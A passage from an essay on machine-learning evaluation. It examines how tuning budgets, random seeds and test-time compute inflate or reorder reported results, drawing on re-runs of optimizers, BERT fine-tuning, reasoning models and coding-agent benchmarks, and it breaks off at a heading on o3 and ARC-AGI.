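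The experiments measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class. The contrastive loss, a 2006 method, scored highest on a dataset of birds, at 68.1%. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on retail products it scored 73.1%, against 76.2%. The best newer losses therefore improved on the contrastive loss by less than 5%, whereas papers had reported improvements of more than 100%. On a stricter measure, which takes more of the ranked results into account, the largest gain was about 13%.

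Unequal tuning was only part of the cause here. Many papers had copied very low scores for the old losses, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a fraction of the available image pairs. One widely cited paper used a stronger underlying network than its competitors. Most papers also used no validation set and reported the best test score seen during training, so the winner's curse inflated their results.

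In all four fields, the method that lacked tuning was usually an older one, in a paper whose authors preferred a newer one. The studies therefore show that a published ranking can reflect tuning effort, but not that richer groups win by tuning more, because a poor group can neglect its baselines as easily as a rich one. If anything, the results are encouraging for small groups, since old methods that need little computing power did better than their reputation suggested.

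Groups that lack the resources to compete with a tuned result usually lack the resources to check it too. Lucic and colleagues reported that repeating their experiments would take 6.85 GPU-years, or about 60,000 GPU-hours. Li and Talwalkar needed several months and tens of thousands of dollars. Melis and colleagues, who had DeepMind's computers and Google's tuning service, wrote that more reliable comparisons seem to need more compute, and suggested "leagues" in which every model would have the same fixed budget.

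### Re-runs in 2025 and 2026

The same problem has turned up with large language models. The standard optimizer for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is AdamW, a variant of Adam. Inventors of newer optimizers have claimed that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, the researchers tuned one hyperparameter at a time and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. They measured speed by how much text a model needed to reach a given loss, or prediction error.

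The usual baseline was weak. Several of the papers that claimed a twofold gain used AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By changing only the learning rate in that recipe, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, which would save a laboratory 29% of its training text. For the largest model the advantage fell to about 1.1 times, which would save 9%.

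The remaining gain seems to be real. The best optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, consistently beat AdamW in these tests. They treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both also outperformed AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. The gain may be small for large models, but at that scale even a few per cent is worth a lot of money.

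Comparing optimizers by training steps and by running time can give different results, because the newer optimizers do more calculation at each step. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that Muon and SOAP reached a final loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps, but took 1.45 and 1.72 times as long, respectively. Their lead shrank but did not disappear when measured by running time.

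*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 candidate settings each on two small language models and two small image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal time, Muon still won on images but lost its lead on language, where AdamW's average loss over the whole run was 3–7% lower. The tests used a basic implementation of Muon on a single GPU, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that faster versions on larger models could reverse the result.

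They also measured how much worse each optimizer does when a group can try only a few of the 23 candidate settings. With one setting chosen at random, the average loss was 13.7% worse than the best setting's for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With ten settings, the gaps were only 0.7% and 0.1%. Muon's advantage on language with equal data was only 3–4%, so a group that tried a single setting would probably have done better with AdamW, even ignoring running time.

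Tuned baselines have also erased apparent gains from models for tables of data. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) takes models pretrained to work on new tables without further tuning and applies them to features extracted from images, sound and text. In an early version of the experiments, this approach beat a simple untuned baseline by 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. The researchers themselves found that the gain vanished when the baselines included XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, with 50 tuning trials on the same features.

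In some comparisons, it is hard to tell whether the methods were tuned equally. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) presents a benchmark for databases of linked tables. Only one of the existing deep-learning methods it compares came with a public tuning procedure. The developers of the others had either not disclosed how they tuned or not tuned at all. The benchmark's creators gave methods different numbers of trials, mainly because some need far more computation to run, and published those numbers. They plan to run everything again once they have a better way to standardise budgets.

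By contrast, *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) found that tuning alone recovered only a small fraction of the gains AI agents made over published baselines in 20 scientific benchmarks. Ten of the baselines were already tuned. The researchers compared two runs of the same agent, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same budget of eight GPUs for 12 hours, but in the second run the agent could change only hyperparameters. On Mars-Bench, a set of tasks with images of Mars, tuning alone gave about a tenth of the improvement, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the underlying network with a different one. Tuning therefore explains little of a gain when the baseline is reasonably good and the new system differs in substance, but much more when the competing methods are variations on one idea, as optimizers and losses often are.

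### Whether equal trials are fair

The re-runs rest on the assumption that a comparison is fair when every method gets the same number of trials. Card and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can guarantee fairness. Their logistic regression and neural network have different hyperparameters, so 50 trials may cover one model's possible settings more thoroughly than the other's. Equal trials also do not remove the advantage of long experience with a popular method, which narrows the search.

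Wen and colleagues found that the best value of weight decay, a hyperparameter that keeps weights small, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. Many earlier studies had used one value for every optimizer, which favours whichever optimizer that value suits. Similarly, Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss on batches of 32 images. When they raised this to 256 on the bird dataset, most of the results hardly changed, but one of the weakest losses, FastAP, matched the others.

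The number of hyperparameters also matters, because ten trials can cover the range of one hyperparameter well but not the ranges of six. Lucic and colleagues thought it fair that methods with fewer hyperparameters have this advantage, because anyone who uses a method will face the same search. Teja S and colleagues defined an optimizer as an algorithm together with a recommended range for each of its hyperparameters, since a good range is part of what a user needs. They found their ranges by running a large preliminary search on the benchmark tasks and keeping the settings that came within 20% of the best result. They did not count the computation this search used, on the grounds that others can reuse the ranges. By the same reasoning, a company could run thousands of uncounted trials to find a narrow range for its new method, and then win a contest in which every method gets 20 trials.

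Giving each method the same number of trials also ignores how long each trial takes. In the sentiment experiment, one run of logistic regression took about 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one run of the network took 39 seconds on a GPU. In the time the network needs for 16 trials, logistic regression could run about 400. The network would still win eventually, but it would need more than the 10 trials that were enough when both methods had equal numbers. Measuring the budget in time instead of trials does not always change the result. Teja S and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both measures, while Akhtar and colleagues found that the winner on language models changed.

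Hardware can affect the result even when everyone tunes with care. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers much the same ground as Wen and colleagues but ranks the optimizers differently, with improved versions of AdamW ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. They used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which sit partly idle unless the batches are large, and large batches suit Muon. The other benchmark seems to have used one to eight GPUs and, in its most thorough tests, much smaller batches, which suit the versions of AdamW that average out noise. Each ranking may be right for groups with similar hardware, in which case a small group may be making a mistake if it adopts the optimizer that a large group prefers.

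These objections matter more when the measured difference is small. Differences in search ranges could easily explain a lead of 0.5 perplexity points, or an optimizer being 1.1 times as fast. They are less likely to explain why an AdamW baseline doubled in speed after one change, or why a claimed gain of 100% shrank to 5%. They may also bias the re-runs towards older methods such as the LSTM or AdamW, which benefit from years of shared experience. An equal number of trials may therefore understate what a new method could do once people know it equally well.

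A practical response is to compare methods at several budgets. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, recommends tuning baselines as carefully as the new method. For a new tuning algorithm, it suggests adding random search with 2, 4 and 10 times the resources as a baseline. Li and Talwalkar had earlier proposed a similar measure, how much extra compute random search needs to match a new method. If a search method does as well as random search with four times the compute, a group using it can match a rival that runs random search on four times the budget. A method equivalent to random search with only 1.2 times the compute would not close that gap.

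### What an unequal comparison can show

Most comparisons will remain unequal, so Card and colleagues suggest a rule for reading them. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the conclusion stands, because more trials would not have made its best score worse. If the method with the larger budget wins, the result is ambiguous, because the cause could be the method, the budget or both. They give the example of comparing a new language model after 50 trials with the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for 1,500 rounds. If the new model wins, it is better, but if it loses, nobody can tell whether it is worse or just less well tuned.

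By this rule, most of the gains that the re-runs examined were ambiguous from the start, because the new method had probably been tuned the most. An ambiguous result can still be correct. DARTS kept a small lead over random search after equal tuning, and Muon kept one over AdamW when the two had the same data.

The rule holds only if the winner's margin is larger than chance would produce and the budget includes everything that went into the method. The margin matters because a group can get a lucky seed whether it runs three trials or three hundred. A team that starts from published settings and runs five trials does little tuning itself, but it relies on all the trials that went into finding those settings. The same applies to a team that uses a pretrained model that needs no tuning.

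The rule gives smaller groups more credit than a leaderboard does. If a university team beats a company's heavily tuned system, the result is stronger evidence for the team's method than a company win would be for the company's, but a leaderboard would rank either winner first. Readers can apply the rule only if they know the tuning budgets.

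## Experiments that change only the random seed

A group can raise its best score without trying new settings by repeating the training with different random seeds and keeping the best run. Scores can also vary after training, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Generating new answers usually takes much less computing power than repeating the training.

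### 2,100 runs of one model

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much training seeds alone can change a score. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on four of the nine GLUE tasks. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a remark about a film is positive (SST).

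Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for each of these tasks by adding a small output layer and training the whole network for three passes through the task's examples. One seed set the starting weights of the new layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters. Another seed set the order of the training examples. They combined 25 weight seeds with 25 order seeds on each of the three smaller tasks, for 625 runs per task, and 15 with 15 on SST, for 225 runs. They kept the learning rate and every other setting the same.

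| Task | Published scores for BERT | Best run | XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 83.8 to 89.2 |
| CoLA | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 to 71.4 |
| MRPC | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 | 89.2 to 90.9 |
| SST | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 95.6 to 96.9 |

On MRPC, the best run of BERT beat three newer models with improved pretraining. On RTE, BERT gained about seven points but was still well behind them. The newer models had not had 625 attempts each, and Dodge and colleagues expected them to improve too with that many. On all four tasks, the expected best score was still rising at the largest budget.

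The seeds for the starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. On RTE, the standard deviation was 6.9 points across all runs, 6.6 among runs with the same starting weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. Much of this spread came from failed runs that scored close to the 53% a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that some seeds are better than others. One set of starting weights came first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. They compared the best seed with the worst on each task, separately for starting weights and data order, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But 25 seeds form 300 pairs, so the most extreme pair will often look significant by chance. If we multiply each p-value by the number of pairs, a strict correction, only two of the eight differences remain significant.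 Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 tasks with five seeds and found that no seed was best on every task.

### How much of the gain was luck

All of these are validation scores, so the best run was chosen and scored on the same questions. RTE has only 277 validation questions. The published 70.0% is 194 correct answers and the best run's 77.3% is 214, a difference of 20 questions.

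The binomial standard error shows how much luck to expect. A model with true accuracy $p$ on a test of $m$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $m = 277$, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is about 2.8 points. The best of 625 normal draws lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If all 625 models had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 78.5%, which is higher than the result Dodge and colleagues reported.

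This overstates the role of luck, because models that differ only in their seeds tend to get the same questions right. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of RoBERTa runs gave the same answer 72% of the time on one version of RTE. If BERT's runs agreed as often, luck alone would put the best run about 7 points above the average instead of 8.5. Even that is probably too high, since some of the disagreement came from runs that were really worse. But luck could still explain a large part of the gain on RTE.

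On SST, by contrast, most of the gain seems to have come from something other than the choice of seed. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.28 points, so the best of 225 runs should be about 0.8 points above the average. That suggests an average of about 94.3, already higher than the published 92.5 and 93.2. Dodge and colleagues also scored each model many times during training, which raised the expected best score further and may have contributed to the gain.

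Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to keep the best seed. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that the seed is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, so researchers should tune it on validation data, and that a paper with one fixed seed underestimates its model's performance. I think keeping the best seed is legitimate for some claims and not for others.

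Anyone who downloads the weights of the best run gets that particular model, but training the same method on new data gives an average run. Showing that a method is better therefore requires reporting its average over runs. Bethard adds that varying only the seed is a poor way to compare two methods, because it leaves out the effect of the other hyperparameters. Of the 85 language-processing papers he read that mentioned random seeds, 24 used a single fixed seed and 24 compared methods by varying seeds alone.

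### A more stable recipe and a cheaper search

The benefit of repeated runs depends on how unstable the training is, and some of BERT's instability was avoidable. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced the failed runs to the standard recipe, which left out bias correction, the part of the Adam optimizer that keeps the first training steps small. Without it, some runs went wrong early, and the lower layers of the network almost stopped learning. Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. They compared 25 seeds of each recipe on RTE, along with Mixout, an earlier remedy.

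| Recipe | Average | Standard deviation | Best of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 7.9 | 74.4 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |

The best of 25 runs beat the average by 16.6 points with the standard recipe and by 3.8 points with the new one. A single run of the new recipe scored about as well on average as the best of 25 standard runs, and it took 20 passes through the data, compared with 75 for all the standard runs together. Mixout had the highest single score because its results varied the most, so it would rank first by best score but not by average. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) repeated the grid of seeds on RTE with ten of each and found that resetting the top layers of the network before fine-tuning also made the results less variable.

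Dodge and colleagues had a remedy for groups that cannot afford many runs. Bad runs often look bad early, so a group can use early stopping, as Li and Talwalkar did in their architecture searches. If it starts $t$ runs, checks them after a fraction $f$ of the training and finishes $p$ of them, the cost in full runs is

$$tf + p(1-f)$$

With a budget of 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of the training and finish the other 11. In simulations, such plans improved results slightly but fairly consistently on all four tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, trying 41 seeds instead of 20 gains at most 0.3 standard deviations. Stopping runs early helps groups with small budgets, but it doesn't close the gap because groups with more computing power can do the same.

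### Reinforcement learning and other sources of variation

The same problem had appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that such a gap can happen but not how often. They also pointed to papers that reported only the best few of their trials. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

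Seeds are also only one source of variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* measured several sources on five tasks by changing one at a time. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search. The combined variation was about as large as the typical gap between successive state-of-the-art results.

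Averaging over many seeds therefore gives less certainty than it seems to. On the task where it worked best, averaging up to 100 runs with different starting weights was only about as precise as averaging two runs in which the researchers had redone everything, including the search. But redoing everything 100 times took 1,070 hours. The paper recommends tuning once and then varying everything else, which took 21 hours and, on most tasks, was much more precise than varying the weights alone.

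### Seeds in answering

Tests for language models can be very short. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models on mathematics problems 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition questions worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 questions.

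They then checked claims that reinforcement learning had improved R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran every model on the same hardware and software and averaged the results of ten seeds on the short tests. AIME'25 is a newer set of questions, which the developers were less likely to have tuned for.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before further training | 28.7 | 22.3 |
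| Open-RS, three versions | 28.9 to 31.3 | 21.3 to 24.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The developers of Open-RS reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found none for STILL-3, which seems harsh given its six-point lead on AIME'24, though it led by only 1.7 points on AIME'25. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks.

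Larger gains held up across random seeds. Models trained on stronger models' worked solutions did much better than the models they started from, and one, OpenThinker, went from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning also helped models with no prior instruction training, although ordinary instruction training usually helped them more.

Longer tests are less noisy, but small differences remain hard to interpret. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use tools to complete programming tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and a typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that spread, the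 best of ten runs would score about 2.3 points above the average, which is as large as many of the improvements papers report.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences, which grow as the run continues. In one example, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs. In one run it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

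Noise of this size does not always change a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight coding agents three times each, and their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top two agents and the last one kept their ranks in every round, and only adjacent agents with similar scores swapped places.

### Seeds in training large models

Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over repeated answers from one trained copy of each model, so their results don't show what a second training run would produce or whether the training method is reliable.

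Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing recipes and training data, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with no randomness in the answers. They estimated the error from the limited number of test questions at 3.4 points either way, and the variation from training at about twice that.

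The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one finding because they had checked it across 15 separately trained models. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, though. Their estimate of the standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, and two of the three runs were almost identical.

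Other methods are much more stable. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a way to teach models to use unfamiliar programming libraries. The paper repeated the whole process, including generating the training data, four times for each of three models, and the standard deviations were between 0.33 and 1.49 points. One model's score rose from 23.4% to 47.8%, a gain too large for any plausible choice of seed to explain.

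### The double bind

Repeated runs let a rich group pick a lucky winner. They are also what an honest group needs in order to show that its improvement is real. To compare two systems, each needs roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the improvement to detect. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 if the researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With Bjarnason and colleagues' typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives 36 runs per system for a gain of 1 point, 9 for 2 points and 2 for 5 points.

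A group that publishes the best of nine runs can therefore expect to gain about 2.2 points without improving its system. To demonstrate a real improvement of 2 points, a group needs nine runs of its own system and nine of its rival's. A group with only enough computing power for one run of each can do neither, and it cannot check other groups' claims.

Many researchers report this constraint. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups like theirs. Zhou and colleagues stopped at five seeds because they lacked computing power. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports three runs per setting and acknowledges that this is too few to establish statistical significance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds on large models because of the expense.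 Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 training runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one. They could not manage either, even with a server of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

Large improvements take fewer runs to demonstrate, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the gain. A small group whose idea adds ten points can show this with a run or two. Groups need the most runs near the top of a crowded leaderboard, where a new entry may lead by less than a point.

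Researchers can also cut the cost of a comparison by using fewer tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) made 52 runs of each pairing it tested, but on one programming task instead of 500, which gives a precise answer to a much narrower question. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test of agents, which requires at least five public trials per task. This makes scores more reliable but entry more expensive.

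Public trials can help groups that did not pay for them. Dodge and colleagues released the records of all 2,100 runs, which anyone can use to study how scores vary. *DeltaSelect* (2026) uses published repeated trials to choose a smaller set of tasks, so that developers can compare two versions of a coding agent at lower cost. It accounts only for randomness between runs of a finished system, so a group still has to train more than once to learn whether its training method is reliable.

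## Experiments that vary the compute spent at test time

Developers can also raise a model's score without further training by letting it compute for longer on each question. This effect is easier to isolate than the effect of tuning because only the compute budget changes.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to spend more compute at test time is to let a model reason for longer. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer limits how many tokens they may write. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so returns diminished, as they do with larger models.

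When a model uses tools, for example to run code, the budget usually covers everything it reads and writes during the attempt. A long attempt can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The software running the model can then replace the earlier part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction, so the model can continue.

A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and select one of the answers. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 76% chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts, but the developer benefits only if it selects a right answer. It can take a majority vote, which works well if the model's mistakes differ from each other. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose the wrong one. The developer can instead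 use a scoring model trained to judge answers. With this method and the compute of 256 samples per question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic did not offer this method in the model it released.

Finally, the test can let a model submit an answer, possibly learn whether it was right, and try again within the same attempt.

### An experiment on seven benchmarks

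In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied all of these except the selector. Their team is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They took three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, and ran them all in the same simple software on five benchmarks:

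- FrontierMath, which has research-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert questions from many fields.
- HealthBench, in which a judge model marks medical answers against criteria written by physicians.
- TerminalBench, in which the model completes tasks on a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, which has long software engineering tasks.

They added earlier data from two hacking tests that the institute had run in a similar way. In one, ten models tried 71 short challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the other, five models tried a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens.

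In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it learned whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it saw only a message that its answer was saved. It could submit up to 999 times. An attempt ended when the model ran out of tokens, when a judge model found three equivalent answers in a row, or when a model with feedback got the answer right.

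McFadyen and colleagues then plotted the score against the number of tokens used. If $s_i$ is the best score that attempt $i$ ever reached, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, the curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the last factor is 1 if the attempt had reached its best score within $t$ tokens and 0 if it had not. With this definition the curve can rise or stay flat as the budget grows, but it can never fall.

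To find the usual budgets, McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on the five benchmarks, such as model announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task. Published scores therefore often leave out test-time compute too, even though some leaderboards now show it. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro set their limits in hours or turns, so the team estimated the equivalent in tokens from its own runs.

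### What the larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual range to the largest budget in the experiment, with the spread across models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
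| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains on TerminalBench and HealthBench look similar, but they came from very different increases in budget. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600 times and the score hardly moved, at least with this software and this judge. TerminalBench's budget grew by only about 40%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The figure of 9 points per tenfold increase is very rough, since it extrapolates from such a small change, but it suggests that extra tokens raise scores substantially on this test. The usual budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes,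 so most published runs probably stop far earlier.

The FrontierMath result is based on 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. On both FrontierMath and HLE, the spread in gains across models is nearly as large as the average gain, which suggests that some models gained almost nothing and others 20 points or more.

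### Credit for any correct answer

Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gain from the first submission to the best cumulative result was largest on HLE, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. Scores rose by just over 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and by about 10 on TerminalBench. These gains overlap with those in the table, so we can't add the two together. A higher token limit added so little on SWE-Bench Pro because the models made most of their useful resubmissions within the usual budget.

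These gains depend more on how many submissions the test allows than on money. Three or four submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but HLE took 12 or 13. Of the published results on these benchmarks that report a submission rule, most were limited to one submission.

The scoring is also generous, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user needs to know which answer to trust. On HLE, retries added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for code, where tests can catch a mistake, but not for an expert question whose answer is unknown. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission from attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models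 often replaced a good answer with a worse one, but did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

McFadyen and colleagues also used the recorded attempts to estimate the effect of splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts. At the largest budgets, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any answer above the median score as a success. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget passed about 23 million tokens, so a group with little money is probably better off with a single long attempt on this kind of task.

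### Newer models and larger budgets

On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models in the main experiment, levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. All ten models in the short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models did better because they could solve more tasks, used fewer tokens on each, or succeeded more often on tasks they could already solve. They counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it at least twice, which removes most lucky successes. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out the network attack because it is a single task. They were more reliable on five and used significantly fewer tokens on four.

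If this continues, tests with a low fixed budget will understate the newest models' abilities the most, and the best scores will go to groups that can pay for long attempts with the best models. The benefit of ten parallel attempts, however, fell with release date on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but long attempts seem to be replacing brute-force sampling of many answers.

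### Budgets that reorder the models

Changing the budget can also change which model leads. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on 2,017 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA. The tests used seven limits on answer length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The table shows the leading model and its score, in per cent, at four of these limits.

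| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3 | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8 |
| GPQA | Llama 3 8B, 7.1 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0 |

The leader changed at four of the nine steps between these limits, and at least once on every benchmark. Lower places changed too. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 32B rose from last at 256 tokens, with about 8%, to second at 4,096, with about 92%.

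With a limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS was clearly ahead on GSM8K and the larger Llama model was clearly ahead on GPQA. The other two changes, both at 4,096 tokens, were small enough to be due to chance.

The smallest model's lead on GPQA at 512 tokens doesn't mean much either. Its 21.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it ran out of tokens. At low limits, the test therefore mostly measures which model writes the shortest answers. Unfinished answers still lower scores at 4,096 tokens, where Qwen failed to finish 60% of its GPQA answers. GPT-OSS led MATH-500 at that limit, but Qwen led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished.

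Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found 1,193 cases in which a model finished with the right answer under a low limit but a wrong one under a higher limit. They attribute these cases to overthinking, but random variation seems a more likely cause. The limit only cuts an answer off and the prompts did not mention it, so a model that always picks the most likely next word should write the same finished answer under both limits. Even then, rounding errors and differences between servers can change the text, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents. Llama 3 8B, which had the most of these cases, ran on three companies' servers.

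All seven limits are far below the millions of tokens used in the AI Security Institute's experiment. The results are most useful to people who need short, cheap answers. They don't show whether a richer group could change the top rankings by paying for longer answers.

### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

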